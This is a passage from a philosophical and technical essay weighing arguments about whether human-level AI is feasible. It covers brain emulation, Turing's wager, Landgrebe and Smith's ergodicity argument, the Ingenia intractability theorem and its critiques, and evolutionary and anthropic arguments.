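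The progress that Chalmers relied on is real but uneven. The slow work on the worm is evidence against the view that a connectome is nearly an emulation. It is weaker evidence that emulation is infeasible, because hardly anyone has tried. The survey's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), estimates that everyone who works specifically on brain emulation could fit into one workshop room.

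### Turing's Wager

Instead of scanning the brain, an investigator might watch what people do and work out which rules would produce that behaviour. Turing (1950) gave a reason to think that this would take far too long. He had written a small program for the Manchester University computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to a number they hadn't tried, even in "a reasonable time, say a thousand years".

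An investigator who entered a new number every two seconds for a thousand years would collect about 16 billion replies, covering fewer than two in every million possible numbers. But the main difficulty is finding the right program, even with enough data. If each unit of storage held one binary digit, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible programs. A sixteen-figure reply contains about 53 binary digits of information, so around twenty replies might be enough to single out the right program. The investigator would still need a way to find it among 10³⁰¹ candidates, and much the same difficulty keeps modern ciphers secure.

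Turing was defending the idea that machines could think against some critics who held that people can't be machines because no complete set of rules describes what they do. He replied that failing to find such rules doesn't show that there are none, since we could also fail to find the rules of a machine that certainly follows them.

In *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager* (2017), Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues apply the argument to neuroscience. They interpret Turing as betting that guessing the Manchester program would take at least a thousand years, and they expect the brain to take longer because it receives tens of thousands of inputs and does far more complicated calculations. Turing gave no figure for the brain. They conclude that modelling the brain is extremely time-consuming, not that it is impossible.

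Scepticism about quick results has held up well. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. The European Commission awarded his Human Brain Project €1 billion in 2013. The project scaled back its plans after other scientists criticised them, and it ended in 2023 without a working model of a human brain.

The wager is much less of a threat to emulation than to attempts to guess the brain's workings from outside. An engineer with access to the Manchester computer's memory could have copied the program in an afternoon without knowing what it did. Thwaites and colleagues agree that measurements inside the brain narrow the search, but they think it will remain unimaginably large. Whether they are right depends on whether investigators can test the parts separately. If a system has 100 parts, with 1,000 candidate equations for each, and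 only the behaviour of the whole is observable, there are 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, combinations to consider. If someone can record what goes into and comes out of each part, 100,000 tests are enough. Recording from the parts of a working brain is still the hardest task for neuroscientists.

### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith think no amount of time will be enough. In an early version of their argument, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they held that an AGI must be able to converse like a person and that no mathematical model of human dialogue is possible. They said people could never collect enough data to train such a machine, because conversation varies as much as human culture does. Language models now converse fluently on almost any subject. Landgrebe and Smith can still deny that these systems have mastered dialogue "in its full generality", but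 their pessimism about training data looks much less convincing than it did in 2019.

Their October 2026 paper is about complex systems in general. Landgrebe and Smith contrast these with logic systems, whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. The parts of a complex system affect one another, several forces act on them together, and energy keeps flowing through, so the system never settles into equilibrium. Its behaviour depends on its context, and even the range of states open to it changes as it evolves. The argument runs roughly as follows:

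1. A computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only by running an adequate mathematical model of it.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social environment.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system, either by writing down equations or by training a program on data.
4. Therefore no computer program will match human intelligence.

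The third premise is the most contentious. To show that training can't supply the missing model, Landgrebe and Smith use the idea of ergodicity.

### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

Roughly, a process is ergodic if one long history of it gives the same averages as a large collection of separate histories. For example, a million rolls of one fair die average about 3.5, and so do single rolls of a million fair dice.

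The exact definition starts from a set Ω of possible states, a probability μ(A) for each set A of those states, and a rule T that moves the system one step forward without changing the probabilities. The system is ergodic if

T⁻¹(A) = A implies μ(A) = 0 or μ(A) = 1.

The condition T⁻¹(A) = A means that the system can neither enter A from outside nor leave it. An ergodic system therefore has no separate regions, each with a real chance of containing it, in which it would be stuck for ever. In 1931 the mathematician George Birkhoff proved that for such a system, and for any quantity f with a finite average,

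lim (n→∞) (1/n) Σ f(Tᵏx) = E[f],

where k runs from 0 to n − 1, x is almost any starting state, and E[f] is the average over all states.

Drawing one of two trick coins from a bag and tossing it forever is a simple non-ergodic process. One coin always lands heads and the other always tails. Over many draws, half of all tosses are heads, but in any one history the share is either 0 or 100%.

Landgrebe and Smith take their example, a gamble, from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, which suggests growth of 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original wealth. Over a long series, a player therefore loses about 5% a round, since √0.9 ≈ 0.949. The table follows players who start with £100.

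| Rounds | Average over all possible outcomes | Player with equal wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | £110.25 | £90.00 |
| 10 | £162.89 | £59.05 |
| 100 | about £13,150 | £0.52 |

After 100 rounds, only about 14% of players are ahead, and a few extremely lucky ones account for most of the average. Anyone who used the average to predict their own result would be badly wrong.

The example explains non-ergodicity well, but it doesn't show that non-ergodic processes can't be modelled mathematically. The calculation above is an exact model of one. Someone who watched a single player for a few hundred rounds could learn both multipliers and their odds, even though the player's wealth never stabilises. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble "does not generalise to real complex systems", which they think lack its regularity. But in that case complex systems are hard to model because they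 lack this regularity, and Landgrebe and Smith need to show separately that they do lack it.

### Learning from past data

A program that learns from examples adjusts itself to make few errors on them. Let f be the program, xᵢ an input, yᵢ the correct answer, and ℓ a measure of how bad an error is. Training reduces the average error on n examples,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

A model's users care about its expected error on future cases, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]. The model's error on the examples is a good estimate of this if the examples and the future cases come from the same probability distribution.

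For example, suppose a spam filter misclassifies 1% of the emails in a large test. If next month's email resembles the test emails, users can expect an error rate of about 1%. If spammers invent a new trick, the rate might be 2% or 50%, and users can't tell which from the test.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings keep producing cases unlike earlier ones. A program will therefore always be used in some situations that its training examples didn't represent, so a low error rate in training doesn't guarantee good performance later.

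They are right that there is no guarantee, but a program may still work without one. A filter that has learned to detect requests for bank details may catch next month's scam even if it has never seen the wording. How well a program handles new cases depends on what it has learned and how the new cases differ from the old, and neither can be inferred from ergodicity. The mathematics also applies to any learner whose evidence comes from the past, including a person.

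### What kind of impossibility this is

Landgrebe and Smith call AGI "mathematically impossible". Yet they accept that a computer could simulate a brain if someone knew the equations and starting state of both the brain and the surroundings with which it exchanges energy and information. They write that simulability in principle is compatible with "the in-practice unobtainability of relevant models". Defenders of simulation sometimes also make knowing the equations a condition. *Toward a formal theory for computing machines made out of whatever physics*, for example, says that a Turing machine can simulate every physical system "whose defining equations are known".

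They therefore hold that AGI is technologically infeasible for everyone, forever. Like other claims of infeasibility, this is compatible with the known-science claim. But a claim about all future people needs an argument that covers every method they might invent.

Rapaport looks for one in Landgrebe and Smith's book and doesn't find it. He separates two claims that they make with the same word, "cannot":

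- **Epistemic Cannot.** There are no currently known mathematical methods for modelling complex systems.
- **Logical Cannot.** There cannot be any other mathematical methods for modelling them.

Landgrebe and Smith assert the second claim, but Rapaport argues that they support only the first. They compare their result to the proof that no algorithm solves the halting problem, but they offer no such proof. They say that mathematicians will find new kinds of model, but they rule out a revolution big enough to model the brain, partly on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either. He also quotes complex-systems experts whom Landgrebe and Smith themselves cite, and who write that such systems "are algorithmic".

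Landgrebe and Smith also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport counters with a 2007 remark by the AI researchers Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel that AGI "appears by all known science to be quite possible". The comparison fails because established laws of physics rule out perpetual motion, and Landgrebe and Smith name no law that rules out AGI.

Their case is stronger on one point than Rapaport allows, because quantum mechanics forbids a perfect copy of a brain, whatever mathematicians discover. But no known law prevents people from measuring the strengths of a brain's connections, so a coarser emulation might still succeed.

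They also object that even an exact simulation would reproduce one history of one brain and wouldn't predict an open environment. That standard is too high for an AGI. A simulated person with working senses would need to respond to events as they happened, which real people do without being able to predict them.

### Imperfect models and other designs

Rapaport uses self-driving cars to illustrate his point that an AGI doesn't need a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith say that such cars need the sort of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Human drivers have never had it, and Rapaport thinks a car that causes fewer serious accidents than they do would be good enough.

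Landgrebe and Smith argue that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail, because its results will "deviate exponentially from reality". Rapaport reads this as a claim about how many steps the computation needs. That seems to be a misreading, since a model can run quickly and still drift. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard is a better answer. If the model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, a copy that drifts is no more defective than the original, whose behavior could have varied as much because of that noise.

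Leaving things out of a model can even be an advantage. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who held that thinking and computation work only because they ignore most of the world's detail. A balloonist who tried to follow every atom of gas would never take off. Rapaport leaves open how large the gap between a model and the real thing can be before the model stops working. Nobody knows the limit for brain emulation, but the worm suggests that the gap may have to be small.

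An AGI need not be a model of a brain. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough. Turing had already suggested another method in 1950, which was to write a simpler program like a child's mind and then educate it. He wanted something quicker than writing the program for an adult mind by hand, which he calculated would take about sixty people fifty years if they never had to throw anything away. Chalmers also lists machine learning and artificial evolution as possible routes, so his case for AI doesn't depend on emulation.

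Current AI systems follow such a route. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Max Schons, who led the survey of brain emulation, says that large language models are in a sense brain simulators, because they replicate certain aspects of human behaviour, but that they don't use the brain's architecture. The obstacles to scanning and recording brains therefore don't apply to them.

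Landgrebe and Smith can answer that an AGI of any design will have to deal with people, markets and weather. These are complex systems, and Landgrebe and Smith think no program can adequately model them either.

### How people manage without a model

People deal with the same environment without a mathematical model of it. Rapaport therefore asks why a machine couldn't also manage imperfectly, as people do, unless people have some mysterious ability that machines lack.

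Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", an ability they call intelligence. They add that much of it is practical know-how, which works unconsciously and for which nobody could ever supply training data.

This reply describes the ability but doesn't explain why a machine couldn't have it. "Without any preparation" is also hard to accept, because an adult has inherited a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years and has spent about two decades learning to use it. A robot can also record its own movements and their results, which is at least some of the data on practical know-how that Landgrebe and Smith say can't exist.

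Their claim that the brain copes without a mathematical model also undermines the argument from the environment. They are materialists, so they hold that a physical system responds adequately to complex surroundings that nobody can model. A program can do this too in a small way. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees through storms and open windows by comparing the temperature with a target and switching the heating on or off, without any model of the weather or of the people who open the windows. General intelligence requires vastly more, but the example shows that a program can respond well to a complex system without predicting it.

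Landgrebe and Smith could still argue that the brain's way of coping is itself too complex for anyone to program. That would be a claim about how hard such a program is to find, and the difficulty of modelling one particular brain is only indirect evidence for it.

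## Whether human-like intelligence can be learned in a feasible time

Most AI companies train programs on examples of what people write and do, rather than scanning brains, hoping the programs will come to behave as people do. Van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that nobody can succeed at this in a feasible time. They concede much more than Landgrebe and Smith do, accepting that human thinking is a form of computation and that some program therefore behaves as people do. They argue only about how long it takes to find one. They call their result the Ingenia theorem, after an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia.

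### The AI-by-Learning problem

Dr Ingenia has a supply of examples, each pairing a situation s with a behaviour a person might display in it, such as a question with a reply. Situations and behaviours are both binary strings, and each situation is n digits long. The examples come from a probability distribution D, which represents human behaviour. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the subset that people might display in situation s.

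In the AI-by-Learning problem, the engineer has to find a program A, at most K digits long, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n),

where s is a random situation from D. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the probability that a behaviour picked at random is human-like. If there are eight possible behaviours and people might display two of them, a random choice succeeds 25% of the time, and the program has to do slightly better.

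The engineer's method may also fail on most attempts, as long as it finds such a program with probability at least δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be tiny, because they only have to be at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d once n is large. With n = 1,000 and d = 2, 1/nᵈ is one in a million.

Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately make Dr Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's:

- Dr Ingenia can draw random examples without any bias.
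- The examples contain no errors or irrelevant details.
- Any method is allowed, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
- The program has to be only slightly better than chance, and the method has to find it only occasionally.
- A program that meets the standard certainly exists.

They reason that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, it must be at least as hard in real life.

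### Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, that is already known to be hard. Someone supplies random examples, each consisting of a string of n digits and a one-digit answer, along with a number k. They promise that one of two cases holds:

1. Some fast program of at most k digits always gives the right answer.
2. No program of at most k digits, fast or slow, is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(nᶜ), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

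For n = 1,000 and c = 1/2, the extra term in the second case is about one in 3 billion, so the best program is hardly better than tossing a coin. The problem is to work out which case holds.

Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. It would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours, set K = k, and run the method to get a program.
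2. Test the program on fresh examples and record how often it is right.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

For example, suppose that when a perfect program exists, one attempt in a hundred produces a program that is right 51% of the time. The probability that at least one of 500 attempts produces such a program is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Testing each program on 250,000 fresh examples is enough to distinguish 51% from 50% reliably. In the second case, no program of the permitted length clearly beats chance, so the method can't return one.

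This procedure takes polynomial time if Dr Ingenia's method does. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so Dr Ingenia can't have such a method.

### The unproven assumption

Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, using a conversion between problems that relies on random numbers. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP.

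The Ingenia theorem therefore depends on the assumption that some problems in NP have no fast method, even one that uses random numbers and occasionally makes mistakes (written NP ⊄ BPP). This assumption implies the better-known conjecture that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of tractable problems. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) points out that nobody has proved either statement, but most experts believe both. In a 2019 poll by the computer scientist William Gasarch, 88% of respondents thought that P ≠ NP. The assumption is reasonable, and there are better reasons to doubt what van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem.

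### Enough data but too many candidates

As with Turing's Manchester program, a learner may easily collect enough examples to identify a good program but have no hope of finding it.

Suppose the right answers come from some program of up to 1,000 binary digits. There are about 2¹⁰⁰¹, or 2 × 10³⁰¹, such programs. Call a program bad if it is wrong more than 5% of the time. The probability that a particular bad program gets m random examples right is less than 0.95ᵐ, which is less than e^(−0.05m). The probability that any bad program at all gets them right is therefore less than 2¹⁰⁰¹ × e^(−0.05m). To bring this down to 5%, the learner needs

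m = (1001 × ln 2 + ln 20) / 0.05 ≈ 14,000 examples.

So anyone who finds a program that fits 14,000 examples can be 95% confident that its error rate is at most 5%. But finding it by trying the programs one by one, at a billion a second, might take 7 × 10²⁸⁴ years.

Now suppose a bank has 631 yes-or-no facts about each loan applicant and approves those who meet every condition on a secret list. For each fact, the list may require a yes, require a no, or ignore it. That makes 3⁶³¹, or about 10³⁰¹, possible lists, so the formula again gives about 14,000 examples.

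This time there is a fast method. The learner lists all 1,262 possible conditions and crosses out every condition that an approved applicant fails. If an approved applicant has no job, for instance, having a job can't be one of the bank's conditions. The remaining conditions fit every example. Approved applicants meet them all, and each rejected applicant fails at least one of the bank's real conditions, which are all still on the learner's list.

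| | Any program of up to 1,000 digits | A list of conditions on 631 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 2 × 10³⁰¹ | 10³⁰¹ |
| Examples needed | about 14,000 | about 14,000 |
| Method | Try each program | Cross out conditions |
| Time at a billion steps a second | up to 7 × 10²⁸⁴ years | about 0.01 seconds |

The number of candidates is almost the same, but the bank's rule has a structure that lets each example eliminate a vast number of them at once. Anyone who argues that AGI is out of reach because there are too many possible programs needs to show that no such structure is available.

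Extra data can also make a search faster. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) describes learning problems that pass through three stages as the number of examples grows. At first, the examples don't contain enough information to determine the answer. With more examples they do, but finding the answer is intractable. With more still, a fast method works, and sometimes a small increase is enough to move from the second stage to the third.

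### The limit on the program's length

Van Rooij and colleagues say that scaling up to human-level situations would take astronomical amounts of time and data. They also think the shortage of good training data fits their result well. But the difficulty in the theorem comes from the search, not from a lack of data. In Hirahara's hard cases, a number of examples proportional to the permitted length of the program is enough to determine the answer.

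The search is also unusual because finding a rule that fits the examples is easy, as Hirahara says explicitly. When a perfect short program exists in these cases, it adds up certain digits of the string and reports whether the total is odd or even. Each example gives an equation about which digits count, and solving n such equations takes about n³ steps, or one second for n = 1,000 on a machine that performs a billion steps a second. The learner can then write the rule down as a list of n digits. The hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program would give the same answers.

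An engineer who cared only about correct answers and had room for the longer list could easily handle these cases. Van Rooij and colleagues let Dr Ingenia raise the limit K by buying more memory. The theorem then applies again, but to different distributions that are hard at the new limit. It doesn't show that the original distribution is still hard.

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant pointed out that if secure ciphers exist, there are rules that no fast learner can learn, however long its program. Van Rooij and colleagues could use this result to drop the length limit, but they would then need a stronger assumption than NP ⊄ BPP.

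### Human behaviour is not arbitrary

The most serious problem with their argument is that they use D in two ways, as Guerzhoy (2024) observes in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Dr Ingenia's task, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a fast program could generate.

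The proof needs the second meaning because it gives Dr Ingenia's method examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, and those examples have nothing to do with people. A method that worked on human behaviour might fail on them and so be no help with Perfect-vs-Chance. If the method has to work for every distribution, the proof is valid, but it shows only that no fast method can learn everything. Computer scientists have known this, under similar assumptions, since Valiant's paper.

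Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess. Photographs are structured too. They contain edges and surfaces, and neighbouring points tend to have similar colours. So an engineer can rule out most distributions before seeing any data.

Guerzhoy also applies the argument to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing "AGI" with "image recognition in ImageNet" throughout the proof leaves the mathematics unchanged and leads to the conclusion that learning to label the photographs is intractable. But in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network that included the right label among its five best guesses for about 85% of the test photographs. Five random guesses from the thousand possible labels would include the right one 0.5% of the time.

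Any defence of the theorem that excludes ImageNet because its photographs have a fixed size would also exclude human behaviour. Such a defence could say that the theorem concerns growth as situations become more complex. But the situations that people deal with also have a limited size, because eyes and ears take in only so much information and human lives are finite.

Van Rooij and colleagues also reject the idea of building an AGI piece by piece. If engineers could quickly train systems to have the separate abilities and quickly combine them, they would have a fast method for the whole, which the theorem rules out. This argument has the same gap, because it assumes that the theorem applies to human behaviour.

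### Attempts to repair the proof

To close the gap, someone would have to prove that human behaviour is itself a hard distribution. Guerzhoy thinks this would be very difficult because nobody has a mathematical definition of human behaviour.

One could try to repair the argument by using only part of human behaviour, but that part would have to be provably hard to learn and also matter for intelligence. People can follow algorithms whose results are very hard to predict. For example, someone who enciphers messages with a secret key produces output that no learner can predict from the messages alone. But other people can't predict it either, so predicting it isn't a reasonable test of general intelligence. The task may also become easy if the examples include the key and the person's working on paper.

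A proof would also have to account for what the learner assumes before it sees any data, which computer scientists call its inductive bias. Averaged over all possible problems, no learning method is better than any other, but a method can do very well on problems that suit its assumptions. For example, the network that Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained looks for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, which makes sense because a cat looks much the same on the left as on the right. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find the right assumptions for AGI, but he argues that nobody has proved they won't.

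Van Rooij and Guest (2026) restated the result for psychologists in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*. They write that the Sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. In the main text, they do not argue that human behaviour is one of the hard distributions, so Guerzhoy's objection goes unanswered there.

The comparison with the Sun also goes beyond the theorem because a proof of intractability doesn't establish how many years learning would take. Suppose two learning methods both take exponential time, one needing 2^(n/1000) steps for situations of size n and the other 2^(n/100). For n = 10,000, the first needs 1,024 steps, while the second needs 2¹⁰⁰, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. To say that the Sun will die first, van Rooij and Guest would need to know both the size of human situations and how steeply the number of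 steps rises with size.

### Worst-case hardness and particular cases

If a problem is NP-hard and the usual assumptions are true, every fast method fails on some cases, but a method may still solve the cases that people care about. For example, finding the shortest round trip through a set of points is NP-hard, but in 2006 a team led by the mathematician William Cook found a round trip through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no other was shorter.

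Hirahara's theorem doesn't show that hard cases are common. Computer scientists don't know whether NP must contain problems that are hard on average if it contains problems that are hard in the worst case. Hirahara calculates that a moderately stronger version of his theorem would settle this question.

Some particular cases are hard. Banks rely on ciphers whose individual messages nobody can read without the key. Even a very capable AGI would probably be unable to break a well-designed cipher, so the forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in claiming that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI. But cryptographers design ciphers to be hard to learn from examples, whereas people usually want others to understand them. Teachers explain things, for example, and speakers repeat themselves when a listener looks puzzled.

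Existing language models offer some evidence here, because they give suitable replies far more often than random strings of letters would. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that such systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard, and they cite stricter tests in which the systems behave differently from people. But failing the standard means doing no better than chance, and the tests don't show that, though they may well show that the systems are not human-like in important ways.

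Real engineers can also use information that Dr Ingenia lacks, such as measurements of brains or the results of a program's own experiments. AI-by-Learning provides only examples of behaviour. In 2017 DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero the rules of chess but no human games. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and within a day it was beating one of the strongest chess programs in the world. Its best moves might not count as human-like in van Rooij and colleagues' sense, since Bₛ contains only what people might do. But AGI has to match human abilities, and imitating human behaviour is only one possible way to do that.

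### Children and evolution as successful searches

Children seem to do what the theorem rules out for Dr Ingenia. They learn to behave like the people around them from few examples that are full of errors. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to common estimates.

But a child starts with a human brain, which evolution had already adapted to learning from other people. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four, so the genome holds at most 6.2 billion binary digits of information, or about 800 megabytes. That is far too little to list an adult brain's 100 trillion or so connections, since there are about 16,000 connections for every digit. The genome must instead contain general instructions for growing a brain that can learn, and growth and experience do the rest. (A fertilised egg also supplies the machinery that reads the instructions,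 which an engineer would have to replace.)

Children therefore show that learning is feasible from a suitable starting point, but not how hard that starting point is to find. Even if 800 megabytes is more than enough to specify one, engineers can't try every string of 6.2 billion digits, so they need a better way to search.

Evolution found a starting point with only chemistry and the earliest living things to build on. Each generation inherited whatever had worked well enough in the last, so evolution wasn't trying genomes at random. It also didn't solve AI-by-Learning, because it had no examples of human behaviour to copy. Instead, it produced the people whose behaviour Dr Ingenia studies.

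Guerzhoy applies the argument to evolution. He supposes that producing organisms with human language is intractable if P ≠ NP. Since physical processes on Earth did produce such organisms, he concludes that either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place here, perhaps with an observation selection effect to explain why we see it. He thinks doubting P ≠ NP is the more sensible choice.

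This dilemma overlooks that P ≠ NP concerns how the time needed grows across all the cases of a problem, while evolution had to succeed in only one. That case may have been easy, or hard but still within reach of billions of years of evolution. Either way, evolution's success gives us no reason to doubt P ≠ NP. It does count against any claim that no physical process could find human-level intelligence, although evolution took far longer than any company can wait.

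### Guarantees and probabilities

The Ingenia theorem shows that, if NP ⊄ BPP, no learning method is guaranteed to find a suitable program in a realistic time for every distribution, within a fixed limit on the program's length. This counts against one argument that AGI is inevitable, which holds that a powerful enough method with enough human data is mathematically bound to find a human-like program in a realistic time, whatever human behaviour is like. A guarantee for human behaviour would require showing what makes it easier to learn than the hard distributions, and nobody has done that.

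Forecasters usually argue that present methods keep improving, or that many well-funded groups are trying different approaches. Few rely on a guarantee. The theorem doesn't contradict these arguments, because a method can work on human behaviour and fail on the distributions in Hirahara's proof. It also doesn't support a low probability of AGI by any given year. Estimating that probability requires evidence about how hard human abilities in particular are to learn. The proof doesn't provide this evidence, because it doesn't depend on any facts about those abilities.

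## What evolution shows about the difficulty

Evolution produced human intelligence without a plan, through random variation and natural selection. Many people conclude that engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it without extreme difficulty. This goes further than the argument from the brain, which shows only that general intelligence is physically possible. That would be true even if evolution had found the brain's design through a one-in-a-trillion accident.

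### The premises

Chalmers offers the argument as a second route to the conclusion of his emulation argument:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

His reason for the second premise is that people can use their intelligence to search much faster than an unintelligent process can. He admits that a critic could resist the premise by arguing that evolution needed "an enormous amount of luck". He therefore suggests adding to both premises that evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously". A critic who believes in extraordinary luck then has to deny the first premise instead, which clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it.

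Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, break the argument into smaller steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably achieve it before too long.
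5. Therefore engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

They grant the fourth premise. The third is plausible but not guaranteed. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that people manage more easily than evolution. But no engineer has built a machine from raw materials that feeds, repairs and copies itself as a bacterium does. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that anyone confident enough in engineers' cleverness doesn't need the evidence from evolution.

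Their main objection is to the second premise.

### Why observers always find that intelligence evolved

A telephone poll overestimates average wealth if only rich people have telephones. An observation selection effect is a similar bias, which arises because observations can only be made where observers exist. Everyone who asks how often intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did, even if it evolves very rarely.

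Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so bats and dolphins are good evidence that it is not that hard. We could not have found ourselves on a planet without intelligence, so our existence may not be the same kind of evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve.

Suppose the universe contains 10²⁰ planets suitable for life. On the "easy" hypothesis, intelligence evolves on 1 in 10 of them, or 10¹⁹ planets. On the "hard" hypothesis, it evolves on 1 in 10¹², or 10⁸ planets. Either way, there are certain to be observers somewhere. Suppose also that each of these planets has the same number of observers, and that we start out thinking the two hypotheses are equally likely.

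If someone had picked Earth at random from all the suitable planets and then found intelligence on it, the easy hypothesis would become 10¹¹ times as likely as the hard one. But nobody picked Earth that way. Philosophers have proposed two main rules for such cases:

- **The self-sampling assumption (SSA).** Observers should treat themselves as picked at random from their reference class. This is the group of real observers, past, present and future, whom they count as comparable to themselves, such as all humans or all intelligent beings.
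- **The self-indication assumption (SIA).** Given that they exist, observers should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over hypotheses on which few do, other things being equal.

Shulman and Bostrom combine the self-indication assumption (SIA) with the self-sampling assumption (SSA). In this case, that means multiplying each hypothesis's probability by the number of observers in our situation.

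| | Easy (1 in 10) | Hard (1 in 10¹²) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 50% |
| Planets with observers | 10¹⁹ | 10⁸ |
| Share of observers who find that intelligence evolved on their planet | 100% | 100% |
| Probability under SSA | 50% | 50% |
| Probability under SIA | all but 1 in 100 billion | about 1 in 100 billion |

Under SSA, our existence doesn't help us choose between the hypotheses, because every observer would find the same thing whichever one was true. Under SIA, we get the same answer as someone who had picked Earth at random, and the second premise looks almost certain.

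The size of the universe matters under some approaches. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, a preprint by two statisticians and an astronomer, use a rule that takes account of the possibility that no observers existed at all. If each of N sites has a chance p of producing observers, the evidence from our existence is proportional to

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ,

which is the chance that at least one site produces them. With 10²⁰ sites, this is practically 1 for both hypotheses, so the odds stay even, as under SSA. With only a million sites, it is still practically 1 for the easy hypothesis but about one in a million for the hard one. Our existence would then favour the easy hypothesis by a million to one. In general, it counts only against values of p well below 1/N, and astronomers don't know how large N is.

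### What each assumption costs

SIA supports the evolutionary argument, but it also leads to implausible confidence. In Shulman and Bostrom's version of the hard hypothesis, intelligence evolves on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Even if biologists found evidence that made this hypothesis a trillion trillion times as probable as the easy one, someone who used SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hard hypothesis is false. Philosophers call this the problem of the presumptuous philosopher, who is sure of a scientific result before looking at the evidence.

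SIA favours intelligence being common, but not as common as possible. If it were very common, aliens might have settled the galaxy before humans evolved, and few observers would see an apparently empty sky, as we do. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, though nowhere near as rare as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

SSA has its own awkward consequence, the doomsday argument. Brewer and colleagues use a figure of roughly 50 billion people born so far. Suppose the total will be either 100 billion or 100 trillion. A person picked at random from all humans who will ever live is 1,000 times as likely to be among the first 50 billion if the total is 100 billion as if it is 100 trillion. Anyone who treats themselves as such a random pick should therefore shift strongly towards expecting early extinction. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication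 Assumption Are Doomed* argues that every rival of SIA leads to this conclusion and to stranger ones. Brewer and colleagues accept the doomsday reasoning as sound but think that other strong evidence can easily outweigh it.

The dispute is still open, so basing a forecast of AGI on SIA alone would be unwise. Someone who prefers SSA can still use evidence about how intelligence evolved, as long as the selection effect doesn't guarantee that we would observe it.

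### Crows, octopuses and elephants

The selection effect guarantees that each ability necessary for human intelligence evolved at least once among our ancestors, but not that it also evolved in other animals. When separate lineages develop the same trait independently, which biologists call convergent evolution, that is evidence that the trait wasn't a fluke.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants separated from our line about 100 million years ago, and some researchers rank their abilities with those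 of the great apes.

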